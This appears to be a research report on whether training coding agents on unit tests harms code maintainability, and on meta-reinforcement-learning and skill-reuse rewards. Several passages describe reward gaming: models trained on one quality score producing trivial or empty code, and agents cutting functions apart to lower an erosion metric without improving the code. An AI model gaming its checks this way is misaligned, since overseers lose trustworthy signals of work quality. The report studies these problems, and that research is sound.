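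Developers train coding agents largely on tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes generating unit tests for a broad range of programming tasks and using the results as the reward. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. Code that repeats a rule in ten places gives the same output as code that puts the rule in one shared function, so both pass. The repeated rule is harder to change later, but the agent receives its reward before anyone needs to change it.

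Evidence that agents write code that is hard to build on does not show that rewarding them for passing tests is the cause. A model could, for example, have learned poor habits from the human code in its training data.

### Adding a type by copying

In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must make the function `add` in a small C++ project work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large whole numbers. Most agents wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, producing four nearly identical lines. A C++ template, which is a single definition with a placeholder for the type, would cover all four types and any others the project needs later. Both versions pass every test, but a separate script that inspects the structure of the code rejects the copies.

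Zhu and colleagues write that 17 of the 23 setups they tested (models with and without agent tools) submitted the copies, but their results table shows 13. The text and table also disagree on the main result, the share of attempts that passed the tests but failed the structural check. The text gives 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%), while the table's counts for the 21 tasks add up to 32 (6.6%). By either count, the tests missed some failures, but it was more common for the code to fail the tests or not compile, which happened in about half of all attempts.

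The setups passed 53.5% of the tasks that needed one change, but only 20.6% of those with several steps in which each change built on the last. Keeping the parts of a program independent of one another was hardest, with two successes in 46 attempts. The agents could read files but not run anything, which probably lowered all these scores. The structural checks also compare a solution with a design the researchers had in mind and don't measure how much extra work a rejected solution would cause, so they can reject code that would be little burden to maintain, such as four one-line copies of `add`.

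### Programs that agents extend step by step

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent's early design choices affect its later work. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent has to extend its own earlier program. The agent starts a new session with the code but without the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and at the last of five checkpoints adds Go, Rust and Java. If it designs every part of the first version around Python alone, it has to rewrite much of the program later.

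None of the 15 models completed a problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 came closest, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function f a mass,

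mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is the number of lines and CC is *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through the function and rises by one with each simple branch. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total. Suppose a program has one function with 25 lines and a CC of 16, and four functions with 16 lines and a CC of 5 each. The first has a mass of 16 × 5 = 80 and the others 5 × 4 = 20 each, so erosion is 80/160 = 0.5.

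Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handles seven command-line options, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never wrote a helper function for them. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects written by people, from hobby code to major frameworks.

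| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | not applicable |
| All 15 models, plain prompt | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2.0% to 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid verbose and over-engineered code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The gap between agents and people is large, but the comparison is imperfect. The human projects are mature, while the agents wrote small new programs in which one overgrown function can account for most of the complexity. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. But each agent step adds a whole feature, while a step in the human projects is a single commit, which may touch only a few lines.

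The last two rows cast some doubt on the idea that messy code causes the failures at later checkpoints. When GPT-5.5 was told to write cleaner code, its erosion fell below the human average and its verbosity came close to it, but it passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Two other models didn't pass more checkpoints either. GPT-5.5's drop may be overstated, because the 29 comes from its best run with the plain prompt. Still, if messy structure were the main obstacle, the cleaner programs should have been easier to extend, and the pass rates don't show that.

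### What earlier changes cost the next agent

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this effect directly. It uses 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The same agent does the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, with the same hidden tests. One run starts from the code the project's developers wrote for the earlier tasks, and the other starts from the agent's own code for them. Any systematic difference between the two runs must then come from the inherited code.

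Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. The agents' completion rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. The table shows the percentage of tasks after which the new tests and all the earlier ones passed, grouped by the condition of the agent's own earlier code.

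| Agent's own starting code | Tasks | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

The whole loss is in the middle row. Two-thirds of the time, the agent started with code that was already broken, and it almost never repaired the breakage. The breakage also lowered the completion rate on the new task by 7.6 points. When the inherited code worked, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain.

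Some of the failing tests may be unfair to the agents. In 26% of the broken cases, the tests relied on names or function signatures that the agent's code lacked, and some tests depend on the developers' own interface choices. When Pan and colleagues counted only code that ran and gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points. The evidence that working code does no harm is also weaker than the bottom row suggests. For the new task alone, excluding tasks that earlier changes had already solved, the estimated difference is −1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a small loss from poor structure.

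This happened in one of their cases, where an agent had to make a scheduling library called parse_crontab work under Python 3, which had dropped the older name `xrange`. The developer had defined the name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places where the current task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. New code from the project's history then used the shared name, and eight of ten tests failed in the agent's version with an undefined-name error, in code unrelated to the task at hand. Part of this failure probably comes from combining the agent's code with additions written for the developer's version, since programmers working from the agent's file would have noticed that the name was missing. But the single definition was a small abstraction that helped with later tasks, and the tests gave the agent no reason to write it.

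### How both results can hold

*SlopCodeBench* measures the form of the code, while Pan and colleagues measure whether the next agent succeeds. Code can get much uglier before it causes an agent to fail, particularly an agent that can read a 240-line function in seconds. The agents in Pan and colleagues' tasks also inherit the structure of a project that people designed, and they have little chance to spoil it in three steps because the typical developer's change covers 17 lines in one file. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* instead design the whole program and extend it up to seven times. On average, their programs went from 3.6 complicated functions at the start to 23.7 at the end.

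Broken earlier features account for many of the failures in *SlopCodeBench* too. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of the new features at 28.1% of the checkpoints, but passed both those and the earlier tests at only 14.8%. So at about 26 of the 196 checkpoints, its code passed every new test but failed at least one earlier test.

It is still unknown whether the form of the code matters over dozens of changes, or how it affects people, who read more slowly than agents. Pan and colleagues looked for structural properties that predicted trouble, such as the size of the agent's earlier change or the number of other functions that depended on it, and found none. But they had only 36 cases in which the agent's own code was the version that failed, too few to detect anything but a strong effect. They found that an earlier change helped when it had already touched the functions that the next task needed.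 As with a tool, the change's value depended on which task came next, which the agent could not know in advance.

### Merges, reverts and reviewers

Companies mostly track whether programmers accept an agent's code and whether they later remove it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI tools had written about 90% of the requests. The share of changes that programmers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

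Flat revert rates are some evidence that bugs did not become more common, but they are little evidence about structure, because nobody has a reason to revert a duplicated function that works. Reviewers are the most likely to object to duplication, but their load doubled over the same period. More of them approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more requests than human review did. Extra maintenance work might also take years to appear, and the data end in April 2026, soon after agents began to write most of the code.

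Acceptance is also an unreliable guide because people choose which tasks to give an agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from five agents merged faster on average than those from people, although four of the five drew more comments. Requests from OpenAI's Codex merged fastest, possibly because people gave it simpler and better-defined tasks.

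Studies that examine the code itself find more to worry about. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 papers on the quality of machine-written code, summarises an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up temporarily, but complexity and warnings from code-checking programs showed a lasting rise. The analytics firm GitClear reports that the share of copied lines is rising and the share of lines that programmers move while reorganising code is falling. We would expect this pattern if abstraction were in decline, but Kadam treats it as weak evidence because it comes from industry data without the checks of a research study. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers had to extend code that others had written with AI help.

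So the first claim is partly true. Agents write longer and more tangled code than people do, and they leave behind broken features that hamper later work. But nobody has yet shown that the tangled code itself does much harm, at least over a few changes.

### Is the reward to blame?

The argument about per-task credit predicts that training on tests makes shared functions rarer when they take more effort than the current tests reward, but it doesn't predict by how much. It also doesn't explain the copies of `add`, because the template is shorter than the four copies, so a test-based reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the copies. Habit from human code, or the order in which the steps arrived, explains that failure at least as well.

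Reinforcement learning could also make code longer for a reason unrelated to what the tests check. Some versions of GRPO average the training signal over the length of each attempt. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong attempt of 1,000, so the model can drift towards long wrong attempts. Kadam considers this bias a plausible cause of verbose code, along with the tendency of models trained on human preferences to give longer answers. Neither effect has been tested directly on code quality, and a model that reasons at greater length doesn't necessarily write longer programs.

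Some evidence counts against test-based reward as the cause. Kadam cites a study that found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT, and others that found similar faults in code from the early GitHub Copilot, which probably had much less test-based training than current agents. GPT-5.5's erosion also dropped after a single instruction, which suggests that training has not removed the model's ability to write cleaner code, though it may have changed what the model does by default.

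Comparisons between successive versions of the same model are also inconclusive. In *SlopCodeBench*, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and then 0.76 over three versions of Claude Opus. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably both expanded their test-based training in this period, but they don't publish how much of it they do or what else they reward.

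### Before and after training

A comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning removes most of these uncertainties. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 tasks that their company, Surge AI, had built. The reward for a change to an existing project was

R = (1 if every test of existing behaviour passes, otherwise 0) × (share of new tests passed)

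Each attempt is scored by the fraction of new tests it passes, so passing three of 12 scores 0.25, but an attempt that breaks even one old test scores zero. The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, where the task is to add new features to real projects, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts at the same task. The original model sometimes broke existing features without noticing, while the trained model kept track of what had to keep working. They read only tasks that the trained model had newly solved, which biases the comparison in its favour. Still, the same kind of damage accounted for the loss in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and here a reward based entirely on tests seems to have reduced it. Training on tests can therefore improve one part of maintainability, provided that the reward includes old tests as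 well as new ones. The published comparison covers tests passed and steps taken, so it doesn't show whether the trained model's code became more or less tangled.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same point and compares two rewards for training models on programming-contest problems. With a reward for correctness alone, the smallest model solved 46.9% of the problems, but only 20.6% with a program at least as fast as the median human solution. When the reward also required speed, the share solved at that speed rose to 31.3% and correctness stayed about the same. Training for correctness alone had left the model well short of the speed it could reach, because the reward did not include speed.

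Abstraction may be in the same position, with two important differences. A clock can measure speed, although Chambon and colleagues needed larger tests, dedicated machines and several changes to GRPO before the measurements were steady enough to train on. No comparable measure exists for how easy a program will be to change. The two rewards also show only what a model doesn't learn from correctness training. To find out whether the model also loses abilities it had, researchers would have to compare its code from before and after the training.

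### Rewarding quality directly

Developers have tried to include code quality in the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) converts the output of pylint, a program that checks Python code without running it, into a score between 0 and 1. Pylint catches unused variables, unreachable code and some overly complex code. REAL, the method in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), combines this kind of analysis, aimed largely at security flaws, with tests of whether the program works.

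The tests are essential. Kadam reports that some models trained to raise a single automated quality score learned to produce trivial code. In the extreme case, an empty file would satisfy a checker that only looks for faults, because it has no unused variables, security holes or complicated functions. The usual remedy is to reward quality only when the program passes its tests, as Mehta and colleagues' formula does. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends this for secondary goals in general.

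A gate stops the model from submitting nothing, but the model can still improve its quality score without improving the code. Suppose developers rewarded low erosion among correct programs. A function with a CC of 24 counts in full towards erosion. If the agent cuts it at arbitrary points into three functions with CCs of 9, 9 and 8, its contribution to erosion falls to zero, but a reader now has to follow the same logic through three pieces that make no sense separately. Orlanski and colleagues designed erosion to measure agents that aren't trying to lower it, and it may work well for that purpose but badly as a reward.

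Kadam found this problem across the literature and in new experiments. Agents that repeatedly fixed whatever a code checker flagged reduced the number of warnings, but a separate model rated the code lower for every model tested. Training methods did better than generating several programs and keeping the best, but only on the warnings that their own checkers counted. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any kind of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. For example, *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) credits its reward with producing well-structured programs, but the result it reports for general Python code is a gain of 19.3 points in tests passed.

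### An experiment that would settle it

The causal claim is therefore plausible but unproven. An easy first step would be to measure erosion and verbosity in the solutions Mehta and colleagues already have from a model before and after training, on the same tasks and with the same agent program. Their starting model had almost certainly already been trained on tests, though, so the comparison would show the effect of a little more such training and could miss damage from the first round.

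A full test would start from a model that has had no reinforcement learning on tests, as Chambon and colleagues did with Qwen 2.5. It would need changes to real projects rather than contest problems, because there is no reason to abstract code that nobody will extend. Researchers would train one copy on new tests only, a second on new and old tests, and a third with an added reward for how well the next change goes. They would save versions throughout training and have each complete the same new tasks.

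The same separate agent would then make the next several changes to each version's code. If the trained models made these changes themselves, their greater skill could hide the faults in what they had written. The main comparison should include only starting code that passes all its tests, since broken features would otherwise outweigh any effect of structure. If training on tests makes code less maintainable, the separate agent should succeed less often, or need more work, on code from later in the training. The second copy would show whether tests of old behaviour are enough to prevent this. Human programmers should also make some of the changes, because they may struggle with code that an agent handles easily.

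The experiment would need about 2,200 later tasks for each version to separate a success rate of 55% from one of 52% by two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if every version were tested on the same ones. Pan and colleagues had 647 later tasks that started from working code.

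## Meta-reinforcement learning: credit for returns in later attempts

Per-task training credits an action only with the reward of the task in which the agent took it. The most direct remedy is to add up rewards over several tasks or attempts. *Meta-reinforcement learning* does this by giving an agent several attempts at one task and crediting the early attempts with the success of the later ones. Researchers developed it mainly to teach exploration. Tool making poses the same problem as exploration, in which an agent accepts a lower chance of success now to learn something that helps later.

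The papers call each attempt an episode and the whole series a trial or meta-episode. This report has used "episode" for the span over which training adds up rewards, which here is the whole series, so "attempt" is a clearer name for each part.

### Two attempts at a maze

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to find a target in a maze. The agent had two attempts at each maze, with the same layout and target position both times. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step. The researchers kept its internal state between the two attempts and reset it before the next maze, so the agent could remember where the target was without any change to its weights.

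Training maximised the total discounted reward over both attempts, so the agent gained from searching efficiently and remembering what it saw. If only the first attempt had been scored, it would have had no reason to remember the layout once it had found the target. The name RL² refers to the two levels of learning, a slow one that changes the weights over many mazes and a fast one that takes place in memory within a single maze.

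Successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and second attempts 39.1. In mazes larger than those in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When Duan and colleagues allowed five attempts, the third to fifth took about 43 or 44 steps in the small mazes, so the agent did not improve after the second.

### Ignoring the reward of early attempts

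An agent rewarded for every attempt may still settle for the first reward it finds. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested RL² on Krazy World, a grid in which the colours of the tiles and the effects of the controls change from one trial to the next. Some tiles earn a point, some kill the agent and some need a key. The RL² agent usually found one goal tile and then stopped exploring.

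Their variant, E-RL², labels the first few attempts as exploratory and sets their rewards to zero when it computes the return:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ γʲ · rⱼ · χ(xⱼ), summed over the steps j from i to the end of the trial

Here rⱼ is the reward at step j, γ is the discount, and χ is 0 in an exploratory attempt and 1 in any other. The agent still sees the rewards in exploratory attempts, so it can learn which tiles give them, but training gives it no credit for collecting them. E-RL² had the best final score on Krazy World, though its results varied a lot early in training. In a second test, it also solved many of the mazes, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

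*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that zeroing early rewards can help when the pursuit of immediate reward blocks exploration, though it makes the training signal sparser. In tool making, it would also hide the reward lost by making the tool. Suppose the tool from the earlier example, which lowers reward by 0.05 now and adds 0.03 in each later task that uses it, is used only once. Making it loses 0.02 overall, but if training ignores the present task's reward, the agent receives only the 0.03 credit and learns to make the tool. Zeroing early rewards could therefore lead to too many tools, whereas per-task scoring leads to too few.

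### LaMer

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to language models with a system called LaMer. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at a task, and the trial ends if one succeeds. Each attempt starts from the same initial state, so an agent that hits a mine in MineSweeper can use what it learned about the board when it tries again. After a failure, the harness prompts the model to reflect on its mistakes and write a concise plan for the next attempt. The reflection and the record of the failed attempt then go into the context window.

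The return has two discounts. Let r(n, t) be the reward at step t of attempt n. The return within an attempt is

g(n, t) = r(n, t) + γ_step · r(n, t+1) + γ_step² · r(n, t+2) + …

and the return that training assigns to the action is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γ_traj · g(n+1, 0) + γ_traj² · g(n+2, 0) + …

LaMer uses two discounts. The first, γ_step, applies between steps of one attempt. The second, the *cross-episode discount* γ_traj, applies between attempts and is 0.6 by default. A successful attempt earns a reward of 10 and a failed one earns 0. Ignoring γ_step, an agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets credit of 3.6 for each action in the first attempt, 6 in the second and 10 in the third. Training also credits the reflection the model writes between attempts with the reward of the next attempt, so the model learns to write useful notes.

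Every action in an attempt gets the same credit from later attempts, because the second formula adds the same terms whatever t is. A click that revealed where a mine was gets as much of this credit as a click that revealed nothing. Over many trials, training can still reinforce the useful click more, since it should appear more often in trials that end well.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary methods, which credit each attempt only with its own reward. The best of these was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken in the same situation. For each update, LaMer ran eight trials of three attempts per task, and GiGPO ran the same total of 24 attempts independently. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

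| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop, LaMer gave up some success at the first attempt and gained much more later. Its success rate on MineSweeper was 7.9 points below GiGPO's at the first attempt, but 19.4 points above at the second and 7.8 points above at the third. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.36, the later gains total 14.4 points, nearly twice the loss. LaMer had no loss at the first attempt on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The whole board is visible from the start, so the agent has no hidden information to look for and can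 improve only its plan.

GiGPO's agents gained little from extra attempts, partly because they had no record of their earlier ones. When Jiang and colleagues put records and reflections in these agents' context windows, success within three attempts rose from 55.1% to 60.4% on MineSweeper and from 44.1% to 47.9% on Sokoban, but fell slightly on Webshop. About a quarter of LaMer's lead on MineSweeper therefore came from having the records and reflections, and the rest from training with them. The ordinary agents' attempts at a given task were also more alike than LaMer's. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which applies the same kind of training to agents that search for information, gives such repetition as a reason to make attempts in sequence, since a model that samples many answers in parallel may make the same mistake in all of them.

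LaMer doesn't always do worse than GiGPO at the first attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, it solved 47.7% of MineSweeper boards on the first try, compared with 39.1% for GiGPO. With Qwen3-4B, a user who gets only one attempt would still prefer the GiGPO agent on two of the three tasks. A first attempt that buys the wrong shoes also does more harm in a real shop than in a simulation.

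LaMer took about twice as long to train as GiGPO. GiGPO can run all 24 attempts at once, but the second attempt in a LaMer trial can't start until the first has ended.

### What the agent should carry forward

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent carried from one attempt to the next, again measuring success within three attempts.

| Carried forward | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
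| Full record of past attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short note gives more focused guidance, which is also a reason to store a skill instead of a log. The notes need not be well reasoned, however. In one MineSweeper reflection they print, the agent recommends a cell because it isn't next to any revealed cell, then says it is next to a revealed 2. Even a muddled note may help an agent somewhat by steering it away from what it did last time.

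### A reward for improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted training to care about the last attempt most. They reward each attempt for its improvement over the one before. If Rₙ is the score of attempt n and R₀ is zero, the rewards over three attempts add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Everything except the final score cancels, which matches the stated aim. The effect is like E-RL² with every attempt but the last treated as exploratory.

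In training, though, Yang and colleagues also apply a cross-episode discount of 0.6, and then the terms no longer cancel:

R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) + 0.36(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃

The first attempt now has the largest weight. The final attempt still counts for more than it does in LaMer, whose weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 when scaled to sum to one. The formula printed in the paper differs because it adds the full return of each later attempt, which already includes the attempts after it. The third attempt's improvement therefore counts twice, and the sum becomes 0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃. If the code follows the printed formula, an agent gains slightly by failing its second attempt. Yang and colleagues write that their agent has no incentive to do well in its first two attempts, but both discounted sums still reward success at the first.

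Their agent still reached 100% on Webshop, compared with 79.7% for GiGPO, and 77.3% on Sokoban, compared with 71.9%. When Yang and colleagues trained LaMer, it scored 70.3% and 68.8%, below GiGPO on both tasks, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found it well ahead. Both teams started from the same model, but Yang and colleagues turned on its longer reasoning mode and Jiang and colleagues turned it off. The benefit of crediting later attempts seems to depend a good deal on such choices.

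### What a discount does to a tool

Without a discount, the tool that costs 0.05 and adds 0.03 per later task is worth making if three tasks use it. With LaMer's discount of 0.6, those three uses return

0.03 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 0.035

which is less than 0.05, so training discourages it. More tasks hardly help, because each counts for so much less than the one before. Even an endless series returns only

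0.03 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 0.045

The agent therefore learns not to write the tool, however many tasks follow.

The same calculation works for any tool with a known break-even reuse count. If each later task uses the tool once, the discounted uses add up to at most γ/(1 − γ). For a tool that needs N* later uses to repay its cost, the discount has to be at least

γ = N*/(N* + 1)

| Tool | Later uses needed | Smallest discount that rewards making it |
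|---|---|---|
| The invented tool | 1.7 | 0.625 |
| LATM's Python function | 7 | 0.875 |
| Weber and Taneja's template, compared in tokens with Claude Sonnet 5 | 53 | 0.981 |

These are the most favourable cases, since they assume an endless series of tasks that all use the tool. With three later tasks, the invented tool needs a discount factor of about 0.74. If each later task has a one-in-five chance of using the tool, the discount factor must be at least 0.89, even over an endless series.

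A discount between single steps can unintentionally have the same effect. Duan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step. Their agent's first attempt at a small maze took about 52 steps, so at the start of that attempt, the second was worth only about 0.6 of its full value (0.99^52 ≈ 0.59). With the same discount, a language-model agent that writes a tool early in a 40-step task would lose about a third of the credit for the next task.

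Raising the discount didn't always help LaMer. The best value was 0.9 on MineSweeper but around 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop. *Learning to Explore* (2026) tested a related method with its own discount on exploration. It found that a low value brought training back to ordinary GRPO, and that a very high one made agents collect redundant information that interfered with their decisions. A high discount also makes training noisier, because an action credited with the returns from ten later tasks is also credited with the random variation in all of them.

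These results are a poor guide to the right discount for tool making. On MineSweeper, the later attempts made up for the loss at the first so quickly that even a discount of 0.6 left a clear net gain. A tool tends to make up for the effort of making it through small gains over many tasks, so the discount matters much more.

### The same task again

In LaMer, what the agent learns only has to help with another attempt at the same task. A login function with Jay's address hard-coded would be good enough, as it would be for reuse within one long task, so training would reward the agent for saving something but not for making it general.

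The habit of exploring carries over to other kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. On tasks that involve cooling an object, agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for agents given ordinary training. On tasks with two objects to place, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested this on tasks that differed more from the training set. They trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on a maze and on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 on the two new games. The reward was the undiscounted number of successes in three attempts, so successes after the first also counted, whereas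 LaMer ends the trial at the first success.

Under LaMer's rule, an agent that succeeds at its first attempt receives no credit for anything it leaves behind, because no later attempt follows. Agents probably write their best functions in successful attempts, so the rule would withhold credit for the tools most likely to be worth keeping. Under Lin and colleagues' reward, the invented tool would earn 0.06 from two later attempts, slightly more than its 0.05 penalty.

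The investment is also information in the model's memory, and it lasts only as long as the trial. Duan and colleagues reset the network's state before each new maze, and a LaMer agent starts the next task without its reflections. To build a skill library, the agent would need to keep something after the task ends, and training would need to credit it for its use on other tasks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) partly does this. It trains a model, the reflector, to read a batch of another model's attempts at tasks and then write that model's system prompt, or standing instructions. The paper tests the reflector only on types of task that weren't in its training. Such a prompt is closer to a skill than a LaMer reflection is, because it has to work for a batch of attempts.

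Three attempts also give a tool few chances to save more work than it took to make. Lin and colleagues stopped at three because their models can take in only 32,768 tokens, which had to include the complete record of the earlier attempts. A skill library eases this limit, since a stored function takes up far fewer tokens than the attempt that produced it.

Longer horizons are also harder to train on because reinforcement learning can fail to find a good long plan that the network is able to carry out. Duan and colleagues gave their agent 500 pulls on 50 slot machines with unknown odds. It earned 438.9 points on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical rule for this problem, although it had matched or beaten the rule over ten pulls. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the rule.

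## Chains of tasks that reward a skill when a later task uses it

In a *task chain*, an agent does several related tasks in order during training, and the harness carries the skill library from one to the next. Unlike LaMer's repeated attempts at one task, this can reward the agent for making something general. Wang, Yan and colleagues, whose agent wrote `spotify_login`, call their version SAGE (Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution) and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

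### Two tasks in a row

AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks. In one scenario, the first task is to text the user's parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account, and the second is to text the siblings and roommates who don't have one. The agent trained with SAGE took 14 turns on the first task, spent about half of them reading documentation, and wrote five functions. One of these, `phone_get_contacts_by_relationships`, worked for roommates as well as parents. The agent then finished the second task by calling each of the five functions once.

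An earlier version of the same model did worse, failing both tasks. It had been trained on examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not yet with reinforcement learning. For the first task it wrote `get_family_members_without_venmo`, which doesn't cover roommates, so it had to write another function for the second.

At each training step, Wang, Yan and colleagues draw two tasks from each of the 24 easier scenarios in AppWorld's training set and run each pair eight times, which makes 384 task attempts. The library is empty at the start of each pair. Whatever the agent saves in the first task is placed in its context window for the second, so it doesn't need to search the library.

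### How the bonus works

Let r¹ and r² be the scores on the two tasks, each the share of hidden tests that the attempt passed. The rewards are

R¹ = r¹ + [r¹ = 1] · [r² = 1] · [task 2 used a skill from task 1]

R² = r² + [r² = 1] · [task 2 used a skill from task 1]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The table shows what a few pairs earn.

| What happens | R¹ | R² |
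|---|---|---|
| Both tasks succeed, and the second uses a function from the first | 2 | 2 |
| Both tasks succeed without reuse | 1 | 1 |
| The first succeeds; the second uses its function but passes only 60% of the tests | 1 | 0.6 |
| The first passes 60% of the tests; the second succeeds with its function | 0.6 | 2 |

Suppose all eight attempts at a pair succeed at both tasks, and two of them reuse a function from the first task in the second. If the reward were only the task score, every advantage would be zero and the pair would contribute nothing to the GRPO update. With the bonus, the average first-task reward is 1.25. The two attempts with a reused function have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25, so training makes the model more likely to write such functions.

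The bonus is much larger than the benefit of most tools. In the earlier example, writing a general function lowers the chance of success on the present task from 60% to 55% and raises it on the next one from 60% to 63%. If the agent uses the function whenever it is available, the expected reward for writing it is 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.63 ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.60 for not writing it. But the expected reward would still be about 0.72 for a harmful function that cut the next task's chance of success to 30%. The second task has the same problem, because using a stored function doubles the reward for success and so increases the expected reward unless it more than halves the chance of succeeding.

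SAGE therefore directly rewards skill use and only indirectly rewards any benefit from it. The AppWorld results show no sign that this did much harm. Agents trained with and without the bonus succeeded about equally often on tasks where they used a skill, but this is a weak measure because the agents chose when to use one.

### Three rewards compared

Wang, Yan and colleagues also trained their agent with two other rewards. One was each task's own outcome, R¹ = r¹ and R² = r². The other added a bonus of 1 to each task's reward when both tasks succeeded, whether or not the agent reused anything. The table shows results on AppWorld's normal test set, where "all three" is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent completed every task.

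| Training | Single tasks (%) | All three (%) | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| GRPO without a library, after fine-tuning on Claude's examples | 66.1 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| Task pairs, outcome only | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Task pairs, bonus for joint success | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| Task pairs, bonus for reuse (SAGE) | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

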